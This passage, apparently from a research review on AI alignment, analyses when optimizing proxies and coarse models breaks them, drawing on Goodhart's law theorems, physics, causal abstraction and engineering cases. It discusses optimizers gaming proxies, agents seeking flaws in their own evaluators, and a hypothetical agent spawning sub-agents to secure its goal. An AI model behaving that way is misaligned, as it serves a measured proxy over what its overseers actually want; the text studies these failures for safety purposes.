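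The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the general point in a short comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some of the variables, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of them. Not every unconstrained variable does this. Size goes to an extreme because smaller faces leave material for more faces. The objective also ignores the faces' colour, but if all colours take the same resources, optimization has no reason to favour one. Russell's point therefore holds for variables that trade off against the objective, which restates premise 4.

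Asking an agent for a limited amount doesn't rule out extreme plans, because the agent can always bring its probability of success a little closer to 1. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent has to fill a cauldron, and its utility is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. If it pours in four buckets and shuts down, it succeeds with a probability of 99.9%, since the cauldron might not stay full. If it builds further agents that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down or somebody removes water, the probability rises to 99.99%. The expected utility of each plan equals its probability of success, so an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the second plan and may flood the building.

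This result depends on an objective with no penalty for extra effort. The second plan gains only 0.0009, so any larger penalty for building agents would make the agent prefer four buckets. Yudkowsky also considers an agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Both plans qualify, so another part of the agent has to choose between them, such as an algorithm that suggests whichever plan takes up the least disk space. This is again selection for low resource use, and it shows only that the agent might flood the building, because an algorithm that prefers short plans could just as well suggest the four buckets.

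Edge instantiation includes cases where the coarse variable has an ordinary value, such as a full cauldron, and only the plan that produces it is extreme. Abstractions can also fail without any extremes. The insurance plan that rarely pays out is an ordinary cheap plan, and a diet can raise total cholesterol through LDL without raising anything to an unusual level.

### A theorem about what a proxy leaves out

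*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns Russell's point into a theorem. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of them (J < L). The person always prefers more of each attribute, but each uses up part of a limited resource, so the robot can't raise them all forever. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The robot raises the proxy's value step by step until it can raise it no further.

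If the robot settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some of the resource without changing the proxy, and use that resource to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose these start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero (figures added here for illustration). If the system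 raises revenue and quality equally while lowering the other two equally, total utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four are at 5. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and quality are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, which lowers total utility to 14.1.

A second theorem concerns how bad the result can get. Its main condition, compactness, means roughly that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, optimizing the proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness is also necessary for this guarantee.

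In this model, the proxy value is a coarse description, and the omitted attributes are the underlying details. The argument about abstractions relied on a separate assumption that something favours the unusual states. In this model, this follows from the shared resource, because any of it left in an omitted attribute could have been used to raise the proxy value.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2020, published four reviews of it. One reviewer thought the results depended heavily on the assumption that utility and cost rise with every attribute. This reviewer reduced the first theorem to the claim that an optimal agent will move as far as it can in any direction that makes more utility available elsewhere. Another reviewer called the assumption unjustified. A third objected that the model presupposes an AI that can take arbitrary actions, which no system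 could do at the time. That objection has weakened as companies build AI agents for a growing range of tasks.

The first reviewer's point is fair, but it makes the theorem easier to apply, because we can check whether reducing an omitted attribute frees something the optimizer can use. If it does, the attribute is at risk. The theorem gives no reason to expect harm if the optimizer would have to use up resources to reduce the attribute.

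### When a proxy does harm and when it merely helps less

Even if the optimizer drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, people may still be better off than before. If diversity and well-being had started at 5 each in the example, total utility would have started at 12, and 14.1 would be an improvement. The philosopher Sven Neth makes this objection to compactness in *Against Proxy Optimization*: the condition guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall low enough, and in many cases it can't. Neth also finds compactness too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. Proxies can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

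He proposes two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so the state that maximizes the proxy can't be one of them. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. In that case, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

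Neth's example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Their sum is the true utility, neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, a total 2.39 below the best. Someone who started with both at 3 had 6 and loses 1.75. Someone who started with both at 2 had 4 and gains 0.25. The proxy, the constraint and the final state are the same in both cases, so whether optimization did harm depends only on the starting point.

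Actual Balance is plausible when things are already going fairly well and the proxy omits something important. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it stipulates that losing the omitted feature would make things worse than they are now. It also concerns only the end of the process, so, as Neth points out, the result doesn't show how long optimization helps before it starts to hurt.

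*The reverse Goodhart problem* asks why the divergence should be for the worse. For any true value V that falls short of the proxy U, there is another value, V′ = 2U − V, that exceeds U by the same amount. If U is 100 and V is 20, V′ is 180. Someone with values V′ would be delighted with the same optimizer. The theorem about omitted attributes suggests an answer. If V is U plus some omitted goods W, then V′ is U − W, which describes a person who dislikes everything the proxy leaves out. V and V′ are equally likely only if people dislike what their proxies omit as often as they value it, which seems unlikely when they chose those proxies because the rest was hard to measure.

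Recent statistical work shows that a proxy can stop being informative without doing harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form. They model the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, and optimization as keeping only the cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold, then raising it.

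In the benign case, both parts of the proxy, the goal and an independent discrepancy, follow bell curves. As the threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among the cases above it falls towards zero, as Goodhart predicted. Selecting on the proxy still works, though, because the expected goal keeps rising. If the goal has a variance of 2 and the discrepancy has a variance of 1, the expected goal is about two-thirds of any high threshold.

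In the strong case of Goodhart's law, large discrepancies between the proxy and the goal tend to occur when the goal's value is small. Raising the threshold on the proxy then selects for large discrepancies, and the expected value of the goal falls from its average of 1 towards its minimum of 0. Whether optimization does harm therefore depends partly on whether the discrepancy is linked to the goal. A shared resource can link them, because using more of it to raise the proxy leaves less for the parts of the goal that the proxy omits.

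### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers should limit the optimization of general-purpose AI because they can't know beforehand when it will turn harmful. Trained models never fully satisfy their objective, they say, because data, computing power and model capacity are finite. The objective also never fully captures what developers want, because nobody can write human preferences as a formula. The effect of this mismatch under strong optimization depends on how often it takes extreme values. Without a formula for the goal, they say, nobody can work out how the mismatch is distributed or at what point more optimization becomes harmful. They think the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default, and fear that it could end in an irreversible loss of control.

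The mathematics does not fully support the claim that the strong form is the default. Maier and colleagues hold that avoiding it requires extreme values to be rarer for the discrepancy than for the goal. But if both follow independent bell curves, the goal keeps rising with the threshold even when the discrepancy has four times the goal's variance, with an expected value of about a fifth of the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that in their strong case, the goal falls faster when extreme discrepancies are rarer. Showing that harm is the default would require evidence that large discrepancies usually reduce the goal. Trade-offs over shared resources are a better reason to expect this than the frequency of extreme discrepancies.

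The claim about the breaking point is stronger, although the reason given for it is not quite right. People can measure things they can't write as a formula. For example, a developer could ask people to judge a sample of a model's actions and compare their verdicts with the proxy. But as with the one-in-a-million failure, such a sample can easily miss rare cases that a strong optimizer may find, so ordinary testing can't reliably locate the breaking point for failures of this kind.

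We might still notice the breaking point when we reach it. Neth suggests optimizing a proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping and looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, not how high it is. He admits that even this can be hard to tell, and that the effects may be delayed. The method also fails if the damage is irreversible, which is what Maier and colleagues fear.

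They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. But a safety margin is a distance from some danger point, and they have just argued that nobody can locate that point. Their argument supports less optimization when the stakes are high and mistakes are permanent, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular limit is safe, or whether it gives up large benefits unnecessarily.

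Limiting optimization also offers little protection when a small amount is enough to cause failure. The planner in the 100-cell room needs to compare only two ways of heating it, and it picks the wrong one because it costs a cent less.

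## The case that good abstractions survive optimization

People often act on coarse variables, and the variables mostly keep working. Engineers describe the gas in an engine by its temperature and pressure and push their designs hard towards efficiency, yet the gas doesn't end up in an unusual arrangement that ruins their calculations. One possible explanation is that the effects of the details beneath a coarse variable fade before they reach anything people care about. Another is that a well-chosen variable has no underlying states in which it fails. A third is that such states exist, but nothing pushes an optimizer towards them. Each explanation would undermine a different premise of the argument that strong optimizers break abstractions.

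### Details that wash out

The core of the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that the physical world lends itself to abstraction because only a small summary of a system's details matters far away from it. An air molecule's exact position affects its neighbours almost at once, but collisions soon scramble that information, and someone across the room can detect only a few overall quantities such as temperature. If this is right, good coarse variables are not arbitrary human inventions, and most of the details an optimizer could change make no difference at a distance. Even in the 100-cell room, the heat from the one hot cell would spread unless something held it in place, and the desk would eventually warm up.

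Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this idea precise. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. It is a natural latent over several parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, the parts are independent, so someone who knows it learns nothing more about one part by examining another.
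- **Redundancy:** anyone can work out the latent from each part alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any chunk with enough molecules gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy holds approximately. Because molecular motion is chaotic, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about a distant chunk beyond their shared temperature, so mediation also holds approximately.

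Wentworth and Lorell prove that such variables carry over from one observer to another. Suppose two observers make the same predictions about two chunks of gas but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. If the first observer's latent also satisfies redundancy, the second observer's latent determines it, because both chunks contain the information in the first latent and any information the chunks share must be in the second. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because the second observer could use either chunk itself as a latent, so the first observer's latent has to be recoverable from each chunk alone. An AI that fully explained how the chunks are related would therefore have something equivalent to temperature in its model, even if the rest of the model were alien.

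Redundancy also makes a variable hard to fake. When one cell of the room is at 2,050°F and the other 99 are at 50°F, the average is 70°F, but thermometers in different places give different readings, so the average is not a natural latent. To make every chunk of air read 70°F, an optimizer has to heat every chunk, which makes the desk warm too. This is a good reason to expect some abstractions to resist optimization, but only if the objective requires the readings to agree. An objective that specifies only the average doesn't require this.

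It also matters whether the two conditions hold for chosen states or only for typical ones. Wentworth and Lorell define both conditions, and the allowed errors, under a fixed probability distribution. For instance, they measure a failure of redundancy by the average uncertainty about the latent, in bits, that remains after someone examines one part.

One of their own examples shows how much such an average can hide. Carol has a coin whose bias she doesn't know, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians usually agree, and after seeing one batch she has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make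 up roughly 6% of the possibilities. For a fair coin, the uncertainty is about one bit, so the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. Someone who wanted to defeat Carol's predictions could give her a fair coin every time, making her uncertainty about 17 times the average.

The theorems remain true, but they describe coins drawn from Carol's distribution. They don't cover interventions, and an optimizer that picks the coin replaces that distribution.

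### Rare states of a gas

Physicists have dealt with a version of this problem since the nineteenth century. The laws of thermodynamics concern coarse variables, and some microstates of a gas would violate them.

Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, explains how physicists derive the behaviour of coarse variables from the motion of particles. They discard the details they consider irrelevant, run the detailed laws forward for a moment, discard the new details, and repeat. They could instead run the detailed laws all the way and discard details only at the end. If both methods give the same answer, the starting state is "forwards compatible", a term Robertson takes from the philosopher of physics David Wallace. This is the commuting condition again, applied to predictions of how a system changes over time rather than predictions of an intervention's effect.

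Some states fail this test. After a drop of blue ink has spread through a glass of water, the water looks evenly blue. If someone then reversed the velocity of every molecule, the ink would gather back into a drop, because the laws governing the molecules work equally well forward and backward in time. A coarse model that tracks only the shade of blue in each region would wrongly predict that the water stays evenly blue.

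Wallace (2012), in *The Arrow of Time in Physics*, describes the standard account, in which all but a very small minority of states, measured by their volume in the space of possible states, evolve towards equilibrium. Physicists then assume a reasonably smooth probability distribution over states, which gives the exceptions almost no weight. In *The Logic of the Past Hypothesis* (2011), Wallace had concluded that deriving this behaviour requires an assumption about the early universe, but not about how low its entropy was. In the later essay, he says that the assumption that matters is the smoothness of the distribution over micro-states. Te Vrugt (2021) finds that a simple starting state is not enough, since the influence of past details also has to fade quickly.

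These assumptions work very well for gases that nobody has specially arranged. Suppose a box contains 100 molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or right half. The chance that all of them are on the left is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. If the molecules took up a new random arrangement a billion times a second, they would all be on the left about once in 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

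Anyone with a piston can push all the molecules of a gas into one half of its container in a second. Slowly compressing a gas to half its volume at room temperature takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule, so 100 molecules need about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A litre of air needs about 70 joules, roughly enough to lift a 7-kilogram weight by one metre. The chance that all the molecules in that litre would gather in one half by themselves is 1 in a number with more than 10²¹ digits. Adding molecules increases the work in proportion to their number, but makes the arrangement exponentially less likely to occur by chance. The rarity of a state under the base distribution therefore determines how long we would have to wait for it, but not how much work it takes to produce.

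Thermodynamics still describes the gas well after the piston compresses it. To refute the idea that a coarse model is safe because the states where it fails are rare, we also need a case where someone easily prepares such a state.

### Spin echo

Physicists have been preparing such states since soon after the discovery of nuclear magnetic resonance. *Information in statistical physics* describes the oldest kind of experiment, the Hahn spin echo, which uses a liquid whose atomic nuclei act like tiny magnets:

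1. The nuclei start out nearly all aligned with a magnetic field. A radio pulse tips them sideways, so that they all point in the same direction and the liquid's sideways magnetization is as large as possible.
2. Each nucleus then rotates at a speed set by the magnetic field at its location. The field varies slightly from place to place, so the nuclei fan out until their directions cancel and the total magnetization is close to zero.
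3. After a time τ (here a duration, not the abstraction map), a second pulse flips the nuclei. One that was 30° ahead of the average is now 30° behind, and one that was 50° behind is now 50° ahead.
4. The nuclei keep rotating at their old speeds. In another interval of length τ, the fast one gains 30° and the slow one loses 50°, so both are back in line. The magnetization returns to its maximum, and the liquid emits a signal called an echo.

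After step 2, the order survives as a correlation between the direction of each nucleus and the strength of its local field. A coarse model that tracks only the total magnetization leaves out this correlation, so it predicts that the magnetization will stay near zero. The magnetization instead returns to its largest possible value.

Experimenters don't need to set the nuclei one at a time to achieve this. Robertson quotes Wallace's definition of a simple distribution as one that somebody can specify in a simple way "without specifying it as the time evolution of some other distribution". The fanned-out nuclei don't qualify, because the easiest way to specify their state is to say that they were aligned and then evolved for a time τ. But experimenters produce the state in the same way, by starting with a simple state and letting it evolve. So two pulses and a wait may be enough to produce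 a state that would be hopelessly hard to find by random sampling or to describe nucleus by nucleus.

Philosophers of physics have long argued about the experiment. Robertson reports that some, including Ridderbos and Redhead, reject coarse-graining altogether because of it. Robertson thinks this goes too far, because the nuclei are clearly not in a forwards-compatible state and so nobody should expect the method to work on them. Robertson's only explanation for why such cases are exceptional is that "nature is kind". This is a good defence of coarse-graining as a scientific method, but it doesn't ensure that the method works when someone, rather than nature, prepares the state. *The spin-echo system reconsidered* treats the second pulse as part of the preparation, and points out that every experiment involves preparing a system in some initial state.

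Nobody can prepare the corresponding state for an ordinary gas, and *Information in statistical physics* calls reversing all the velocities in a gas unfeasible. The Hahn echo is easy by comparison because the disorder of the liquid smooths out the interactions between nuclei, so each nucleus can be treated separately. Strong interactions between nuclei would eventually degrade the reversal, according to *Loschmidt echo in many-spin systems* (2017). Engine designers can rely on thermodynamics because no valve or spark plug controls individual molecules.

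This protection depends more on which states an optimizer can reach (premise 3) than on how rare the bad states are. Robertson similarly argues that the second law of thermodynamics might not look like an obvious regularity of nature to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature small enough to manipulate single molecules.

### Variables with no failing realizations

When a coarse variable fails on some micro-realizations, perhaps it was just badly chosen. The spin echo suggests how to repair such an abstraction. *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010) argues that physicists were using the wrong coarse description. During the experiment, the direction of each nucleus becomes correlated with its position. Once the coarse description includes those correlations, its entropy never decreases, and the apparent violation of the second law disappears.

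According to Robertson, physicists already choose their variables to get coarse descriptions that are autonomous, meaning that one can predict how the described quantities will change without using the discarded details. For example, the centre of mass of Cambridge's population summarizes where everybody is, but it is useless if the only way to predict its movement is to follow each person and average again.

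Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, turn the requirement into a definition. They put two micro-states *i*₁ and *i*₂ in the same causal class only if setting the system to either one gives every outcome *j* the same probability:

P( j | man(i₁) ) = P( j | man(i₂) ) for every j

Here man(*i*) means manipulating the system so that its micro-state is *i*. The coarse variable then records only which class the micro-state belongs to.

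They demonstrate this with a simulated brain experiment in which 100 model neurons respond to images. A horizontal bar in the image makes some of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a 30-hertz rhythm with probability 0.8. The images fall into four causal classes: those with only a horizontal bar, only a vertical bar, both or neither. The position of the bar and the noise in the image make no difference. The algorithm recovered these four classes from 10,000 images and the simulated responses. It also left out a conspicuous rhythm in the remaining neurons that was unrelated to the images.

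An optimizer can't exploit a causal class, because every image in the class gives the same chance of the effect. If it is told to show an image with only a horizontal bar, it can pick the strangest such image and the chance of a pulse is still 0.8. With a coarser variable, such as "contains a vertical bar", the chance is either 0.8 or 0, depending on whether the image also contains a horizontal bar. Chalupka and colleagues prove that their classes are the coarsest description that loses no information about effects.

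The philosopher James Woodward calls a closely related idea conditional irrelevance. Detailed variables are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome, given a coarse variable, if changing them while the coarse variable stays fixed doesn't change the outcome. Total cholesterol fails this test because the split between LDL and HDL still affects heart disease. If a coarse variable passes, premise 2 is false for that outcome, and no optimizer can make the abstraction fail, whatever its strength or costs.

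### The same effect on what, and by which actions?

In the 100-cell room, the relevant causal classes are easy to find. If five cells surround the desk, the coarse variable should be the average temperature of those five. An optimizer told to bring this average to 70°F with the least heat will warm each of the five cells by 20 degrees, which takes 100 units of heat instead of 2,000. The desk is then warm, as the coarse model predicts.

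But the air around anyone on the sofa across the room is now at 50°F. The micro-states in the new class all have the same effect on the desk, but not on the sofa. We could add the sofa to the list of outcomes and split the classes accordingly, then do the same for the houseplants and the water pipes, but each addition can make the classes smaller. If the list included everything anybody might care about, few micro-states might still be grouped together. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that causal classes may turn out to be barely coarser than the micro-states, and they regard the existence of useful classes as an empirical question.

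Whether states have the same effect also depends on which actions we consider. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives the example of how today's outdoor temperature affects tomorrow's. "Today's temperature" could mean the temperature of the air around the sensor or the regional average. The two are nearly the same for someone who only observes, but warming the air around the sensor has almost no effect on tomorrow's weather, while warming the entire region has a large one. Similarly, before we can say how gross national product (GNP) affects employment, we have to decide which of the many policies that could change GNP count as interventions on it.

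*Phenomenological Causality* therefore proposes defining causal relations by what a chosen set of elementary actions changes, so a person with a different set of actions may be dealing with different causal relations. In its example of a daily schedule, the hours spent on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24, so nobody can change the hours of work alone. Two extra hours of work could come out of sleep or television. We can't predict the effect on someone's health if we know only that they work ten hours, and an employer who wants those ten hours has no particular reason to take the extra two from television rather than sleep.

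Even Chalupka and colleagues' definition of a causal class averages each micro-state's effect over unmeasured background conditions. Suppose the only outcome is whether a pulse occurs. One image always causes a pulse in hungry animals and never in fed ones, while a second image does the reverse. If half of all animals are hungry, both images cause a pulse with probability 0.5 and belong to the same class. An experimenter who can tell which animals are hungry can produce a pulse every time, or never, while showing only images from this one class.

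People also have to learn the classes from a limited number of experiments. The algorithm of Chalupka and colleagues works perfectly only if similar micro-states have similar effects, and it uses a trained classifier to sort the untested states. If one untested image in a million has an unusual effect, the classifier will probably group it with the images it resembles. The learned class then contains an image that lacks the effect shared by the rest of the class, although the true causal class contains no such image.

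The defence is therefore strongest where the relevant outcomes are few and well known, the system's actions are limited, and people can test their effects thoroughly. A thermostat that controls one heater in one room nearly meets these conditions. The defence is much weaker for a system that can act in many ways in a world where people care about many things, because nobody can list in advance all the outcomes that states in the same class must share.

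### Whether anything pushes towards the failures

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, asked why anything should select for failing states, even if they exist and the optimizer could reach them. The question was a response to Wentworth, who had argued that proxies which look roughly fine break down under a lot of optimization pressure, and had cited central planning in the Soviet Union. To DragonGod, these failures look like adversarial Goodhart, where people with their own goals, such as factory managers, exploit a target. A single AI system contains no such people. If it is actively trying to break its own safety properties, DragonGod argued, its designers have already made a massive mistake somewhere else. So it seems odd to demand that those properties withstand an adversary.

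Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that designers should not build agents that search for inputs which fool their own evaluations. An agent that searches for the plan its internal evaluator rates highest will, in effect, search for the evaluator's errors. But agents don't have to work this way. Someone who wants a million dollars tries to earn it, not to find the plan most likely to convince them that they have it. They start from methods that have worked before and consider only a tiny fraction of possible plans. They may also know that their judgement is fallible and avoid situations that would exploit it. For example, they would have good reason not to read a genie's book written to be as convincing as possible.

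The behavior of trained systems gives this view some support. Training strongly optimized the language model GPT-3 to reduce its prediction errors, but the model doesn't act to reduce them. For example, when someone asks what it should learn from next, it doesn't choose the most predictable text. Strongly optimizing a system for some quantity therefore doesn't necessarily produce a system that optimizes that quantity itself.

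The way an agent generates its options matters too. Suppose a program searches for images that a face detector rates highly. If it can search all possible arrangements of pixels, it may well find a meaningless pattern that gets an extreme score. If it draws 10,000 images from a model trained to produce natural-looking faces and keeps the top five, they will probably all be faces. The detector has the same flaws in both cases, but the second search rarely encounters images that trigger them.

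Other writers answered DragonGod that the pressure comes from the optimization itself and requires no malice. Soviet factories gamed their targets because that was the easiest way to meet them, not because they hated the government. Likewise, players of a tabletop game who discover that the rules let them mix bread, garlic and a weak potion into a huge explosive can ruin a carefully planned battle without meaning any harm to the person who wrote the rules. Within an AI, this pressure could come from the planner, because its job is to find options that do well by whatever standard it has been given.

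Turner's objection shows that this outcome is not inevitable. Suppose an agent has learned to want diamonds, but its concept of a diamond also covers a cheap fake. An agent that sticks to what it has learned will visit jewellers and study geology, and neither will lead it to the fakes, because making them requires a different process. An agent that invents new methods and compares their prices is more likely to find the fakes. Similarly, the kind of thinking that leads someone to open a print shop for profit could also lead them to counterfeit banknotes. An agent's habits therefore protect us less the further it searches beyond them, and people want capable agents partly because they find methods nobody has tried.

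Turner's advice also addresses mistakes in an agent's evaluations, but cost alone can favour an unusual underlying state even when the evaluation is right. The planner that heats a single cell to save a cent on the fan correctly predicts that the average temperature will be 70°F, so it would choose the same plan even if we removed every error from its judgement.

The search may also happen outside the agent. Suppose a landlord installs ten heating controllers, none of which plans anything. Nine always run the fan, and one never does because of a fault. If the landlord compares the bills and keeps the controller that is cheapest to run, it will be the faulty one.

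## Evidence from systems that were optimized through a coarse model

Engineers, chemists and AI researchers often optimize a design on a simplified model because the detailed calculation is slow or expensive. They can then test the result on the detailed model or the real system to see whether the optimizer has found a state where the simplified model fails. Some of these tests found the predicted failure, while in others the simplified model had led to the right answer.

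### Checkerboards in structural design

Suppose an engineer wants to make the stiffest possible bracket from a fixed amount of metal. In topology optimization, a program decides which parts of the design area to fill and which to leave empty. It divides the area into small squares, called finite elements, and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then adjusts the densities a little at a time to increase the stiffness.

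To calculate stiffness, the program has to know how the metal moves under a load. The simplest models track only the four corners of each square and interpolate the movement in between. This works well for a solid sheet or any other region where the density is even. But optimizers that used it often produced regions of alternating solid and empty squares, like a checkerboard. This happens for the following reasons:

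1. The solid squares of a checkerboard touch only at their corners. Real metal joined at single points would bend there under almost any load, so the true stiffness is close to zero.
2. The coarse model can't represent this bending, because its interpolation is too simple for the sharp deformation around a corner. In the model, each solid square stretches evenly, as it would inside a solid sheet.
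3. Half of the squares are solid, so the model gives the checkerboard half the stiffness of a solid sheet. No real pattern that is half metal and half holes can be that stiff in every direction.
4. The program also penalizes partial densities, because nobody can manufacture half-solid metal. In a popular version, a square with density ρ gets ρᵖ times the stiffness of solid metal. If p is 3, an even region with a density of 0.5 gets 0.5³, or one-eighth.
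5. The checkerboard therefore appears to be four times as stiff as an even region with the same amount of metal, so the optimizer chooses it.

Even a weak optimizer that takes only small steps will reach the checkerboard, because making alternate squares slightly denser and the others slightly lighter raises the predicted stiffness.

Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in their review *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, attribute these checkerboard regions to bad numerical modelling. Díaz and Sigmund (1995), in *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, compared checkerboards with evenly distributed material and concluded that the checkerboards' calculated stiffness was artificially high. Engineers had at first believed that the regions were some sort of optimal microstructure, a reasonable guess because dividing the same amount of material around more and smaller holes generally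 makes a structure more efficient.

A better model of the metal can prevent checkerboards, which supports this diagnosis. A filter can also exclude them during the search. Elements with eight or nine points instead of four mostly prevent checkerboards, but in one example this worked only while the exponent p was below 2.29. A larger exponent makes an even region so weak in the model that a smaller overestimate is enough to make the checkerboard score better. Sigmund and Petersson warn that many commercial programs automatically smooth the final picture, which hides the checkerboard without correcting the design.

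### An evolved circuit

The digital description of a chip is a coarse model of its physics. It represents every signal as a 0 or a 1, although voltages vary continuously. Designers keep the description accurate by avoiding certain arrangements of components and by coordinating the parts of a circuit with a shared clock.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, let an evolutionary algorithm ignore these rules. The algorithm configured 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire, using 1,800 bits of settings. The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone, which many people thought was impossible. It had no clock, and each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 1 or 0.1 milliseconds.

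The algorithm tested 50 candidates per generation on the real chip and bred the next generation mainly from the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly. The algorithm had run about 205,000 tests, while the chip had 2¹⁸⁰⁰ (about 10⁵⁴²) possible settings. So few tests were enough because the score rose with small improvements in the average output voltage. Earlier experiments, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, had failed. The score therefore had to include some of the detail that the digital description leaves out.

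Thompson watched the output on an oscilloscope while the circuit evolved and saw waveforms that he says would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. He fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 mattered, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Fixing one of these unconnected cells severely damaged the circuit's performance, although the digital description implies that it should make no difference. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

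The circuit also depended on conditions that a digital designer could normally ignore. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

This experiment supports two premises of the argument. The search reached a state where the digital description fails (premise 3), and the task favoured such a state (premise 4) because the circuit could measure time only through the physical behaviour of its cells. But the algorithm scored each candidate on the real chip, without relying on the digital description, so Thompson got the circuit he had asked for. The failure would only hurt someone who later trusted the digital description, for example by assuming that the same settings would work equally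 well anywhere on the chip.

### Learned models of atoms

Chemists use a coarse model to guide the search for stable materials. Atoms tend to settle into low-energy arrangements, so a program can look for a stable structure by moving the atoms until the energy stops falling. The standard way to calculate the energy, density functional theory (DFT), is slow because it works out how the electrons are distributed. A machine-learned potential, trained on many DFT calculations, leaves out the electrons and predicts the energy from the positions of the atoms.

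A search for low-energy arrangements of atoms favours those whose energy the potential underestimates. *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026) describes a learned potential for lead with "holes", where a few atoms sat only 1.3 to 1.7 Å apart, compared with about 3.5 Å between neighbouring atoms in solid lead. Simulations that sampled the possible arrangements never entered these holes, because the holes take up so little of the space of arrangements. But when the researchers minimized the energy of high-temperature structures, many ended up in a hole. Fewer did with a different minimizer, so the result depends on the route the optimizer takes as well as on the flaws in the model.

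A low average error doesn't rule out such failures. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues, 2025) studied potentials for six small molecules, including aspirin. Potentials trained on ordinary simulations of a molecule accurately predicted further snapshots from those simulations, but their errors were about a hundred times larger at the molecule's stable structures and at the energy barriers between them. The team then searched each potential for stable structures, using the same algorithms as for DFT. All seven learned potentials produced unphysical structures, in which the molecule's bonds had changed or a hydrogen atom had more than one bond. An older method that retains a simplified treatment of the electrons produced none.

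Cărare and colleagues also added training data from the paths between the true stable structures. This made the potentials much more accurate at those structures, but it also made them produce even more unphysical structures. Extra training data can evidently improve a model in the regions the data cover while making it worse elsewhere.

One might hope to catch these errors by comparing several models. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested this with three widely used potentials. At a stable structure, the energy rises whichever way the atoms move. If a potential wrongly predicts that it falls in some direction, a minimizer will follow that direction and may settle in a structure that isn't really stable. Liu and colleagues compared predictions with DFT in cases where two potentials outvoted the third:

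| Majority prediction | Times DFT agreed |
|---|---|
| The energy rises | 55 of 57 |
| The energy falls | 5 of 56 |

Even when all three potentials predicted a fall, DFT agreed in only 5 of 14 cases. A minimizer moves only in directions where the predicted energy falls, so it acts on the unreliable predictions and not on the reliable ones. When Liu and colleagues used DFT to continue minimizing ten structures that the potentials treated as new and stable, nine returned to a known structure. The researchers chose which materials and directions to test, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. A fourth potential avoided the error in all three materials they tried it on.

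### The same search with and without a failure

Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of strong optimization on such potentials in *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*. They used twelve potentials to search for the lowest-energy structures of twelve compounds. Each search started from random arrangements and evolved a population of 100 structures over 100 generations, so it minimized the energy about 10,000 times. If a search missed the known answer, they repeated it up to four times. They then checked the best candidates with DFT.

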